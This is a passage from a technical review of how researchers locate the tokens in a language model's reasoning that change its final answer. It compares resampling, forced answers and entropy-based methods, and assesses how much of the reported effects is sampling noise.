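In the multiplication example, someone with unlimited time could work out 408 from the question, so in the standard information-theoretic sense the written steps add no information about the answer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) attributes counterintuitive results like this to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computation. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead define information relative to what a limited observer can extract, and computation can create this kind of information. A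 forced answer depends on what the model can work out with the little computation it has left, and a useful written step reduces the remaining work.

An unfinished step can have the opposite effect. Dalton tested two versions of the model Olmo 3, one from early in its later training and one from the end, on 100 addition problems. Without any reasoning, they answered 99% and 98% correctly. When Dalton supplied two thirds of a written solution and forced an answer, accuracy fell to between 17% and 22%, depending on which version wrote the solution and which one answered. With the complete reasoning, it recovered to between 89% and 96%. The original solutions had ended correctly on 90 and 97 of the problems, so most were on their way to the right answer when the forced answers were wrong, although Dalton didn't resample from the cuts and the outcome distributions there are unknown. Dalton suggests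 that a partial calculation can make an intermediate result more likely as the forced answer, even if the model still has the information it needs for the final one.

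## How does resampling find decision points?

Resampling measures the outcome distribution before and after a token, so it can detect whether that token changed the likely answer. It takes a lot of compute, and its estimates are noisy enough that a sizable share of the decision points in published studies are probably sampling noise.

### The procedure

The researcher starts with one text the model has written (the base text) and estimates the outcome distribution at every cut between two tokens. If the estimates just before and just after a token differ by more than some threshold, the token counts as a decision point.

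In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate how many tokens it takes to resample at every position. In a text of T tokens, each continuation is T/2 tokens long on average, so generating N continuations at every position takes about N × T²/2 tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens and 64 continuations per position, that is 32 million tokens.

Even with 64 continuations, the estimate is rough. If the true share of correct continuations is half, the measured share has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 9. Neighbouring estimates will therefore often differ by 5 or 10 points even when the true share hasn't changed. The studies below differ mainly in how they reduce the number of continuations needed and how they decide that a difference is too big to be noise.

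### Forking tokens in GPT-3.5

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The base text for each question was GPT-3.5's greedy answer. At every position, they took up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%, drew 30 continuations from each, and combined the results by the averaging rule. A second model, Gemini Flash, extracted the final answers. Analysing each base text took about a million tokens and cost about $2.

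To find sudden jumps, they reduced each outcome distribution to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the text. They then fitted a change-point model, which divides the resulting series into straight segments and estimates the number and positions of the breaks between them.

| Task | Questions with at least one change point |
|---|---|
| CoinFlip (is the coin still heads up?) | 0% |
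| StoryCloze (write a story with one of two endings) | 7% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 27% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 43% |
| LastLetter (join the last letters of four names) | 63% |

Their clearest example comes from HotpotQA. The model must identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972, and the correct answer is Robin Tunney. For the first 33 tokens, Tunney is the most common outcome. Then the model names the actress as Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967, and nearly all the outcomes become Sara. If it writes "Robin" instead of "Mia" at that position, the outcomes are completely different. The model's confidence in its final answer is about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last.

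Many change points are less interesting than this one. In LastLetter, the outcome distribution often stays uncertain until the model writes the answer, so the change point marks only where the answer appears. Others are harder to explain. In one GSM8k problem where the right answer was 21, the leading answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by".

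Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely a base text was to survive sampling. At each position, they added up the probabilities of the alternatives that would have led to a very different outcome distribution, then combined these risks along the whole text. Average survival ranged from 13% in MMLU to 33% in AQuA. They conclude that a single sampled answer can be a very unstable guide to the model's uncertainty. But survival was only 20% in CoinFlip, where most outcome distributions hardly moved. By the averaging rule, if nearly all continuations from a cut reach the same answer, a fairly likely alternative cannot usually lead to a different one, so some of the measured risk is probably error.

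### Searching by halves

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes pivotal token search, a resampling method that Microsoft researchers used to produce training data for the phi-4 model. To avoid sampling at every position, the method first estimates the probability of a correct answer at the beginning and end of a text. If the two differ by less than a fixed threshold, it stops. Otherwise it cuts the text in half, estimates the probability at the middle, and repeats the process on each half until it reaches single tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens with one large jump, this takes about a dozen estimates instead of a thousand.

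But the search can miss decision points. If one token raises the probability of success by 40 points and a later token in the same segment lowers it by 40, the probability is the same at both ends of the segment, so the search does not examine the tokens in between. Abdin and colleagues note that the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the probability moves almost entirely in one direction.

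They also studied a mathematics problem that GPT-4o solved with an initial success rate of 31%, drawing 529 continuations after every token. With that many, a 20-point shift in the success rate is more than six standard errors, too large to be plausibly noise. Writing "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, made success much more likely, and writing "(a)", with a probability of 0.12, put it at risk again. Both tokens were second choices, behind "product" and "b", but many other tokens in the solution were far less probable than "negative" and made little difference.

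A decision point can be a choice between two correct steps, so a pivotal token need not be a mistake. In another of the paper's examples, the model can either cross-multiply directly or multiply both sides of an equation by the denominators one at a time. Both methods are valid, but the model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies.

### Sentences instead of tokens

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and resampling at every one usually takes too much compute. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled at every sentence instead. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They drew 100 continuations from each sentence position in these solutions, which averaged 144 sentences. They left out sentences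 after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

Resampling sentences raises a problem that resampling tokens does not, because the model often makes the same point in other words and the outcome stays the same. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared each replacement with the original, using a model that converts sentences into lists of numbers, and discarded replacements whose meaning was too close. They called the remaining difference in outcomes the sentence's counterfactual importance.

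The 1 − q limit does not apply to this measure or to the distance between two alternative tokens. A sentence that the model would write in some form 95% of the time can therefore score highly, but that score would be based on very little evidence, because only about five of the sentence's 100 replacements would be left to compare.

Sentences that state a plan, and sentences in which the model expresses doubt or backtracks, had the highest counterfactual importance. When the model was forced to answer, calculations ranked highest instead. The two rankings are compatible because a plan largely determines the arithmetic that follows, so a calculation can change the forced answer without changing the outcome, as with 17 × 24. Resampling therefore finds the sentence that led the model to do a calculation, rather than the one where the result became available, which forcing finds.

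Attention patterns inside the network weakly support this finding. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some of them concentrated on a few earlier sentences. Planning, doubting and checking sentences received most of this attention. However, the rank correlation between the attention a sentence received and its effect on later sentences was only 0.22.

Replacing a sentence once may not remove its content, since the model can make the same point again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples repeatedly to address this, which also measures a sentence's resilience, or how persistently its content returns. If a sentence has a small effect in a single round of resampling, it may be unimportant, or the model may be so likely to repeat its content that replacing it once makes little difference.

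### How much of the movement is noise?

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues described GPT-3.5's uncertainty as much more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest. In *Forking Fast*, a follow-up study that revises that picture, they resampled two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, using 1.77 billion tokens. An AI agent called Silico did the research and drafted the paper under human direction.

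When they drew 1,000 continuations per alternative token for two questions, the jagged curves became smooth except for a few sharp jumps. They then split the continuations into smaller batches and compared the estimates. The disagreement between batches shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, and was within about 2% of what random sampling alone would produce. Most of the apparent sensitivity to individual tokens had therefore come from using too few continuations. Scaled up from their figure for 200 continuations, the average difference between two independent estimates from 30 continuations each, the number used in 2024, would be about 0.12.

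Because the true curves are mostly smooth, neighbouring positions contain information about each other. *Forking Fast* therefore looks for change points, then averages nearby estimates within each segment between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, this smoothing helped about as much as sampling 3.3 times as many continuations. With 30 at every token, it helped about as much as sampling 7.3 times as many.

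These gains come mostly from the flat stretches of the curve. Smoothing had no advantage near jumps of at least 0.15 and did slightly worse than the raw estimates near jumps of at least 0.20. Sampling only every sixteenth token blurred the jumps so much that the method effectively missed them. The method therefore saves much less work for someone who wants the exact token at which the answer changed than for someone who wants the whole curve.

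### Cliff tokens

Ko and colleagues searched mathematical solutions for cliff tokens, which they define as tokens that cause a significant drop in the probability of reaching the correct answer. They tested seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 230 problems, sampling one solution per problem and 64 continuations at every position. This took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors.

If p₁ and p₂ are the measured success rates before and after a token, the token is a cliff when:

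p₁ − p₂ > 0.1 + 1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/64 + p₂(1 − p₂)/64]

The 0.1 is the smallest drop the researchers consider worth finding. The square root is the standard error of the measured drop, and 1.645 standard errors is the usual margin for a one-sided test at the 95% level. Together, these terms set the threshold for a measured drop between 0.18 and 0.24, with the highest value when success rates are near 50%. The 1,610 solutions contained 709 cliff tokens.

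In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B had to factorize 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote "2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13", and its chance of solving the problem collapsed at the first 7, which should have been a 3. Other cliffs come before any visible error. In a solution by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another, but neither token was the miscalculated number. When the model then wrote "But wait", the chance rose to 80%, and the final answer was right.

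Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff token, 32.4% recovered and reached the correct answer. A cliff token marks a large shift, so it is a decision point, but often not the last one.

To test whether these tokens cause failure, Ko and colleagues sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token in each incorrect solution. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, 60% of continuations were correct without the token and 23% with it. This is strong evidence because the new continuations were not used to choose the token. The researchers also report that at least one of 64 continuations was always correct when they removed the token. That result was almost guaranteed, because a token counts as a cliff only if the measured success rate before it is at least 18%, and 64 attempts at that rate would nearly always include a success.

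### Cliffs at tokens that were already certain

Ko and colleagues divide cliff tokens into three types. A deterministic cliff is the model's most probable token at a position where entropy is low enough to imply that the token's probability is above 0.99. An uncertain cliff is the most probable token at a position with higher entropy. A sampled-off cliff is a less probable token chosen by random sampling. Deterministic cliffs make up 9% of cliff tokens in Llama-3.2-1B and 48% in Qwen3-8B.

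Deterministic cliffs should not exist, because a token with a probability above 0.99 cannot lower the success rate by as much as 0.01, and the test requires a measured drop of at least 0.18.

The sampling settings strengthen the contradiction. Ko and colleagues used the same settings for the original solutions and the continuations, including top-p sampling, which keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a set total probability. They set that total between 0.80 and 0.95, so a token with a probability above 0.99 reaches the total alone and is the only one that can be drawn. Continuations from before and after the token therefore come from exactly the same distribution, and the true drop is zero.

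Sampling noise can produce false cliffs. Suppose the true success rate is 50% on both sides of a token. Each batch of 64 then contains 32 correct continuations on average, and a drop of at least 16 from the first batch to the second counts as a cliff. The difference between two batches has a standard deviation of about 5.7, so a drop this large happens by chance about 3 times in 1,000. Because the researchers test every token, a 300-token solution whose success rate stayed near 50% would produce about one false cliff. The rate of false cliffs is lower when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

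We can estimate how many cliffs are false alarms. Noise doesn't depend on how probable a token was, so deterministic tokens should make up about the same share of false alarms as of all tokens. In Qwen3-8B, deterministic tokens make up 69% of all tokens and 48% of cliffs. If every cliff at a deterministic token is a false alarm, then about 48/69, or 70%, of that model's cliffs are false alarms. This assumes that deterministic tokens are equally common wherever false alarms are likely, which is only roughly true.

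The new continuations provide an independent check, because a false cliff should disappear when the researchers sample again. The last column of this table shows Ko and colleagues' results averaged over all affected solutions, correct and incorrect.

| Model | Deterministic share of all tokens | Deterministic share of cliffs | Estimated share of false cliffs | Average drop on new continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
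| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 48% | 69% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 44% | 60% | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 45% | 58% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64% | 30% | 46% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 22% | 33% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 17% | 23% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74% | 9% | 12% | 0.26 |

Each of these tokens had a measured drop of at least 0.18 when the test first selected it. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the average drop on new continuations is well below that, and it is smallest where the estimated share of false cliffs is largest. The estimate and the check agree better than one might expect, even though the estimate covers all cliffs and the check covers only the first in each solution. Averaged across models, weighted by the number of cliffs in each, the estimated share of false cliffs is about 40%.

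Another possible explanation is re-tokenisation. If software turns the cut text back into characters and splits it into tokens again, the tokens near the cut can change, and the model then continues from a slightly different input. Ko and colleagues don't say whether they guarded against this, and they don't discuss the conflict between a probability of 0.99 and a drop of 0.18. But re-tokenisation would affect the new continuations too and keep the drop large, whereas the drops shrank, which fits noise much better.

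Ko and colleagues interpret deterministic cliffs as a bias built into a model family. They found that at 44 of the 46 cliffs in Qwen3-8B, the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B preferred the same token. If the cliffs are instead noise, the two models would agree simply because most near-certain tokens complete a word or copy a number, and any competent model would write them.

They also trained models to avoid cliff tokens. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 61.5% to 66.8% after training on either uncertain or sampled-off cliffs, and to 63.7% after training on deterministic ones. With equal amounts of training data, accuracy was 64.5% for uncertain cliffs, 64.0% for sampled-off cliffs and 63.7% for deterministic ones, so these experiments do little to settle whether deterministic cliffs contain anything to correct.

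Cliff tokens can still be real, since the drops in the Llama models were almost as large after resampling. A stricter test, which raises the 0.1 in the formula to 0.2, also removes most of the noise. It cuts the false-alarm rate when success is near 50% from about 3 in 1,000 to about 7 in 100,000, and still leaves 202 of the 709 cliffs.

### Do improbable tokens matter more?

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues asked whether change points were simply improbable tokens that had sent the model off course. They found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point there, and the slight correlation was positive. Many of the strongest change points fell on high-probability tokens. This raises a similar puzzle, because by the 1 − q limit, a token with a probability of 0.95 can move the outcome distribution by at most 5 percentage points, so tokens this probable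 cannot have caused large jumps.

The way jumps are matched to positions may explain part of this. The 2024 method's outcome distribution for a position is the one before the model writes the token there, so the token's effect first appears one position later. When the model writes "Mia", the curve jumps at the next token, "Sara", which is nearly certain by then. An analysis that matches each jump with the token at the same position would find that jumps occur at probable tokens, even if every jump was caused by an improbable token just before it. Bigelow and colleagues don't mention correcting for this.

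Noise probably explains another part. They report that their change-point software often found false breaks in flat curves because it rescales each curve, which magnifies tiny movements. They reduced the problem by tuning a setting by hand and adding a little random noise. Their formula also weights each continuation by its probability. If the continuations were already random draws from the model, this counts probable texts twice and lets a few of the 30 dominate the estimate.

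A more basic reason not to read the missing correlation as evidence against surprisal is that the base texts were generated by greedy decoding. Every token in them was the most probable one at its position, so they contained none of the unlikely tokens that a search by surprisal is meant to find.

Ko and colleagues got a different result with sampled solutions, which include tokens that were not the model's first choice. These tokens make up 3% to 5% of the text but 18% to 62% of the cliffs, depending on the model. They are six to seventeen times as common among cliffs as in the text generally. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the sampled token with the model's first choice raised the success rate at 15 of 17 cliffs where the two differed.

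Most low-probability tokens are nevertheless harmless. At those rates, a 300-token solution contains about ten tokens that were not the first choice, while the average solution in the study has fewer than one cliff of any type. In *Reject Only Critical Tokens*, Ziashahabi, Bakman and colleagues (2025) applied this to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text quickly and a large model rejects tokens to which it assigns too low a probability. They resampled from the large model to find which rejected tokens would have lowered the chance of success, then trained a classifier to accept the others. On school mathematics, the share of drafted tokens that the system kept rose from 45% to 77%, while accuracy fell from 94% to 93%. On competition problems, however, the same setting cut accuracy from 73% to 57%.

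## Are the most uncertain tokens the ones that decide?

Searching a single text for decision points by resampling can take tens of millions of tokens, while entropy takes almost no compute to calculate. The evidence supports using entropy to narrow the search, but not to replace resampling. Low entropy rules out many positions where the choice of token could hardly have mattered, but most high-entropy positions probably don't affect the answer either.

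### The case for forking tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that uncertain tokens matter, in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and computed the entropy at over a million positions. About half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% had an entropy above 0.672. These figures are presumably in nats, which would make the upper threshold about 0.97 bits.

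They then averaged the entropy for each common token. The tokens with the highest averages included "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose", which connect steps of reasoning or introduce assumptions. Those with the lowest averages were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the top 20% of tokens by entropy "forking tokens". Bigelow and colleagues had used that name for tokens that changed the outcome distribution, but here it refers only to entropy.

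Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, found a similar concentration of entropy across 45.9 million tokens from three other reasoning models. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total. Transition words such as "wait" and "but" again dominated the high-entropy tokens, although the paper's list of these tokens includes only complete English words, so it omits digits and symbols.

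Guan and colleagues interpret these words less favourably. In their main example, a model finds the right answer to a geometry problem, makes a small mistake while checking it, and then writes "Wait" repeatedly without making progress. They treat a burst of high entropy as a sign of overthinking, so they stop the reasoning when the average entropy of recent tokens rises well above the average so far.

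To test whether forking tokens matter, Wang, Yu and colleagues varied the sampling temperature separately for positions above and below the 0.672 entropy threshold. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it there also gave much better results than raising it at the low-entropy positions, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense.

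Much of this difference would appear even if no high-entropy token ever decided an answer. Where one token is nearly certain, lowering the temperature changes almost nothing, but raising it introduces spelling and arithmetic errors. If a position has two possible tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 2 raises the unlikely one to about 9%, and a long text has hundreds of such positions. An even choice between two tokens stays even at any temperature. The loss of accuracy when the high-entropy positions became less random is more informative. It suggests that some choices at those positions affect success, but it doesn't identify which ones.

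The paper takes its name from a result about reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens of correct solutions more probable and those of wrong solutions less probable. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained one copy of each model on all the tokens and another on only the 20% with the highest entropy. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over 16 attempts.

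| Model before training | AIME 2024: all tokens | AIME 2024: top 20% | AIME 2025: all tokens | AIME 2025: top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

The average gain across six mathematics benchmarks was 0.5 points for the smallest model, 3.0 for the middle one and 4.1 for the largest. When Wang, Yu and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B on only the lowest-entropy 80% of tokens, its performance fell substantially. The method also did better than full training on Llama-3.1-8B, but they consider that result less convincing because the model scored so poorly either way.

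### Why useful training tokens need not be decisions

Training on a fifth of the tokens can work as well as training on all of them, even if most of that fifth are irrelevant to the answer. One reason is that nearly certain tokens contribute little to training. Training makes a token with probability p more probable by raising its raw score, and the logarithm of its probability responds at a rate of 1 − p. At a position with entropy below 0.01 nats, the most probable token has a probability above 0.998, so its rate is below 0.002. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a rate of 0.5, which is more than 250 times as high. Dropping the most certain half of the text therefore removes very little of the training signal, even if those tokens affect the answer.

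The same quantity, 1 − p, limits how far a token can shift the outcome distribution, so the tokens that are easiest to train are also the ones that could shift it the most. Many of them, such as a "so" that could have been "thus", may still have no effect on the answer.

Another reason is that the algorithm gives every token in a solution the same credit. If a solution succeeds, training reinforces a harmless "so" along with the step that made it succeed. Over thousands of solutions, "so" appears about equally often in right and wrong ones, so the adjustments to it roughly cancel. Adjustments to the decisive choices accumulate, because each of those choices appears more often in right solutions or more often in wrong ones. Training on a selection of tokens can therefore work well even if many of them are harmless, as long as the selection includes enough decisive ones.

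Wang, Yu and colleagues offer another explanation that also doesn't require each token to be a decision. Training on the top 20% of tokens kept the model's overall entropy higher than training on 10%, 50% or 100%, so the model may have kept trying a wider range of solutions for longer. That would benefit training as a whole, but it wouldn't show which token settled the answer in a particular text.

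### Planning, calculation and wording

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for tokens that direct the reasoning, such as those in "let's try a different approach". They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted every token in the remaining phrases as a planning token.

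Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy. But planning tokens are rare, so they made up fewer than 10% of these high-entropy tokens. Many of the others reflected variations in phrasing or calculation. If between half and all planning tokens fall in the top 30%, a high-entropy token is 1.7 to 3.3 times as likely as an average token to be a planning token. High entropy is therefore associated with planning, but it is a weak guide to which individual tokens are planning tokens.

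The 10% figure probably understates how many high-entropy tokens matter. The method finds only stock phrases, so it misses plans specific to one problem, such as substituting k for b + c. It also treats all calculation as routine, although a single wrong digit can ruin a solution. But a planning phrase may be inconsequential if the model would have followed the same plan without writing the phrase.

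Wang, Xu and colleagues also changed the training algorithm to give planning tokens extra credit. This raised one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 68.5% to 73.1% on AIME 2024 and from 60.0% to 65.1% on AIME 2025, compared with the same algorithm without the extra credit. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were mixed. Emphasizing planning tokens and emphasizing high-entropy tokens both improved training, although the two sets overlap only partly, so we can't tell from the improved training which set contains the decisions.

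Entropy can also be high simply because the model is choosing between wordings that mean the same thing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) studies models that answer yes or no to whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact, such as the number of treasury shares on a given date. In one of the paper's examples, the model might write either "company" or "company's". The entropy at that position is high, but both tokens lead to essentially the same statement.

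To separate real forks from synonyms, they devised a method called rollout-based forking token detection, which uses entropy only to choose where to resample:

1. The model writes a greedy answer, and the software selects the five positions with the highest entropy.
2. At each position, it replaces the token with each of the three most probable alternatives in turn.
3. The model writes ten continuations from each alternative.
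4. The position counts as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations end in a different answer from the original.

In one example, the surviving forks were choices between "2024" and "2023" as the date of one number, between two meanings for the other number, and between "different" and "consistent" in the verdict, which states the answer. Pang and colleagues also compared models trained in different ways. In the most accurate model, which had learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning, the most frequent forks were task-specific words such as "different" and "annual". In models trained by two other methods, they were general words such as "but", "if" and "because". Whether connectives matter may therefore depend on the model's training.

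The method corrects for synonyms, but it never samples continuations from the original token, so it can't show whether the replacement changed anything. Suppose that 40% of continuations reach the other answer whichever token the model writes. Each batch of ten then has a 17% chance of containing more than five that reach the other answer, and a position with three alternative tokens has a 42% chance of counting as a fork. These false forks will be rare when the model nearly always gives the same answer, but common otherwise. Sampling from the original token as well would remove most of them.

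### Splitting entropy into three choices

If so many uncertain tokens are connectives, it would help to measure how much of a position's entropy comes from them. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, do this with an exact formula. They divide the vocabulary into scaffolding, meaning connectives and formatting, and content, meaning everything else. If s is the total probability of the scaffolding tokens, then:

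H = H_b(s) + s × H_scaffold + (1 − s) × H_content

H_b(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) is the entropy of the choice between scaffolding and content. H_scaffold is the entropy of the choice of scaffolding token, given that the model writes one, and H_content is the same for content. This identity is standard and holds for any division of the vocabulary into two groups.

Suppose a model has just added 7 and 5. It writes "Wait" or "So", each with probability 1/4, or goes straight to "12" with probability 1/2. The chance that it writes scaffolding ("Wait" or "So") is therefore 1/2. In another text, the model has written "the total is" and is equally likely to continue with "12" or "7".

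| Source of entropy | "Wait", "So" or "12" | "12" or "7" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to write a connective | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Which connective | ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Which content | ½ × 0 = 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Total | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |

Ranking positions by entropy puts the first above the second, even though the model chooses between two totals at the second. Papamichalis and Ruane construct a similar pair of positions. The one with slightly higher total entropy has a content entropy of 0.08 nats, while the other's is 1.34 nats.

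They measured how often this happens in several small models working on school and competition mathematics. Their main scaffolding list has 71 connectives plus formatting such as line breaks and punctuation, but no mathematical symbols. In models with extra mathematical training or distillation (training a small model on text written by a stronger one), scaffolding drove the uncertainty at 26% to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of positions. The share was 19% to 24% in general-purpose Qwen2.5 models and 0% to 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models.

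So scaffolding accounts for a large minority of the most uncertain positions in reasoning models, less than the word lists of Wang, Yu and colleagues might suggest. Their lists rank words by average entropy, and a word can have a high average without making up much of the high-entropy set. The remaining 59% to 74% of positions aren't all substantive, because the split removes only scaffolding and leaves in other kinds of wording. Under the main list, "the" and "of" count as content, and so would "company" and "company's".

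### Can a connective change the answer?

The split could also remove too much. Suppose that, in the example above, the model revises its total to 7 in 80% of the continuations that begin with "Wait", and otherwise always ends with 12. Before it writes the token, the model has a 20% chance of ending with 7 (¼ × 80%). Writing "Wait" raises that chance by 60 percentage points, to 80%. The content entropy at this position is zero, so a search by content entropy would miss this decision point. Papamichalis and Ruane recognize this problem and describe an extreme case, in which a model chooses at random between two connectives that lead to different answers.

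They also tested whether connectives affect what follows. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they substituted different connectives and compared the probabilities of the first content token after each. The connective provided 0.81 nats (about 1.2 bits) of information about that token. This is good evidence that connectives aren't interchangeable, but some of that information would come from grammar alone, since "because" and "therefore" call for different kinds of clause. The measurement also stops at the first content token, so it doesn't show how much the connective affects the answer.

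Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, make a stronger claim for connectives. They measured how closely a model's activations at each token of its reasoning and its activations when it read the correct answer depend on each other, using a statistic that stands in for mutual information. The statistic was mostly low and steady but jumped at a few tokens, which they call information peaks. When they converted the activations at those peaks into the most probable next token, they mostly got words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait".

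Qian and colleagues define a peak as a value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. Peaks made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens, depending on the model. About 0.35% of values from a normal distribution would meet this definition, so the model with 0.5% has hardly more peaks than random variation would produce, while the other five, with at least 1.1%, clearly have more.

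Unlike entropy, these peaks measure information about the correct answer, which may differ from the answer the model gives. Activations can contain that information long after the model's answer has settled. In this respect, a peak is more like a probe reading than a jump in the outcome distribution.

Preventing the models from writing these words provides more direct evidence. Accuracy fell considerably, while banning the same number of randomly chosen tokens had little effect. This supports the view that connectives collectively help models reason, but it is weaker evidence about particular tokens, because a model that can't write "Wait" may stop checking its work. The comparison is fair only if the random tokens were about as common as "So" and "Wait", but Qian and colleagues describe matching only their number.

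If content entropy were the part that mattered, rewarding it during training might help more than rewarding total entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane tested this with small models. The share of problems with at least one correct solution in eight attempts was 39.6% with no entropy reward, 38.0% with a reward for content entropy and 43.2% with a reward for total entropy, and these differences were well within the margin of error. The test was too weak to settle much because the models solved only 3% to 9% of problems at the first attempt, so most groups of solutions contained no correct ones and gave the algorithm nothing to learn from.

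### Keeping only the uncertain tokens

Another way to test a token's importance is to delete most of the reasoning and see whether the model can still answer. Researchers do this mainly to save computation, and they disagree about what to delete. Li and colleagues (2026) reported that deleting 80% of the lowest-entropy steps did not reduce accuracy, while Huang and colleagues (2026) reported that deleting high-entropy tokens could improve it.

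In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, Candussio, Scalena and colleagues (2026) compared keeping high-entropy or low-entropy sentences with keeping random ones. They tested six models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions, forcing each model to answer from part of its chain of thought. With at least half of the reasoning deleted, one 20-billion-parameter model kept 78% to 90% of its original accuracy on AIME 2025 when the remaining sentences were random, 60% to 89% when they were high-entropy, and 40% to 79% when they were low-entropy. High-entropy sentences did worse than random ones for all six models on both AIME 2025 and a set of logic puzzles, though some of the gaps were tiny.

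For individual tokens, keeping those with low entropy beat random selection only in mathematics. Candussio and colleagues attribute this to numbers. Once the context calls for a digit, the model has only ten to choose from, so digits tend to have low entropy. They also contain much of what the model needs for its answer. To separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the broken text, the researchers also gave the model the activations that the surviving tokens had in the full text. With those activations, numbers alone recovered almost all of the original accuracy with 10% to 20% of the tokens kept. Low-entropy tokens other than numbers did worse than random ones.

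Numbers may be so useful for the simpler reason that a model often states its answer before the end of its reasoning, and in a mathematics problem that answer is usually a number. Papamichalis and Ruane checked for this in their deletion experiments. The table shows the accuracy of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics when it received half the tokens of its reasoning. For the last column, they first deleted the final sentence and every earlier statement of the correct answer.

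| Tokens kept | Accuracy with restated answers | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Half with the highest surprisal | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Half with the highest content surprisal | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Random half, scattered | 38.7% | 12.4% |
| Random continuous block | 61.6% | 40.5% |
| Last half | 75.1% | 39.1% |
| All tokens | 75.5% | 41.2% |

Selecting by entropy gave almost the same results as selecting by surprisal. Ignoring scaffolding seemed to help a lot, but most of that gain disappeared when restated answers were removed. After that, no method of scoring individual tokens beat a random continuous block in any of the five settings tested. The deletions also removed some genuine last steps, so the drop from 75.5% to 41.2% overstates how much the model had been copying. According to Papamichalis and Ruane, earlier studies, including the one by Candussio and colleagues, hadn't removed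 restated answers. Some of the apparent value of numbers may therefore come from the answer itself.

These experiments are good evidence against using entropy to shorten reasoning. They are much weaker evidence about decision points, because they measure forced answers. A model can easily answer from the sentence "so the total is 12" even if the total was already certain a hundred tokens earlier.

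### Entropy as a first filter

Entropy could still help choose where to resample, as in the method of Pang and colleagues. A filter can miss decision points or let through positions that don't matter, and these two failures need different fixes.

The usual entropy threshold, which selects the top 20% of tokens in Wang, Yu and colleagues' work, excludes every two-way choice more lopsided than about 60 to 40. A choice between two tokens has at most 1 bit of entropy, and it exceeds the threshold of 0.97 bits only if the less likely token has a probability of about 40% or more. Suppose a model names one winner of a match with a probability of 70% and another with 30%, and never revises the name. The position has 0.88 bits of entropy and falls below the threshold, yet writing the less likely name shifts the outcome distribution by 70 percentage points. Positions with many possible wordings pass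 easily, because entropy increases with the number of alternatives.

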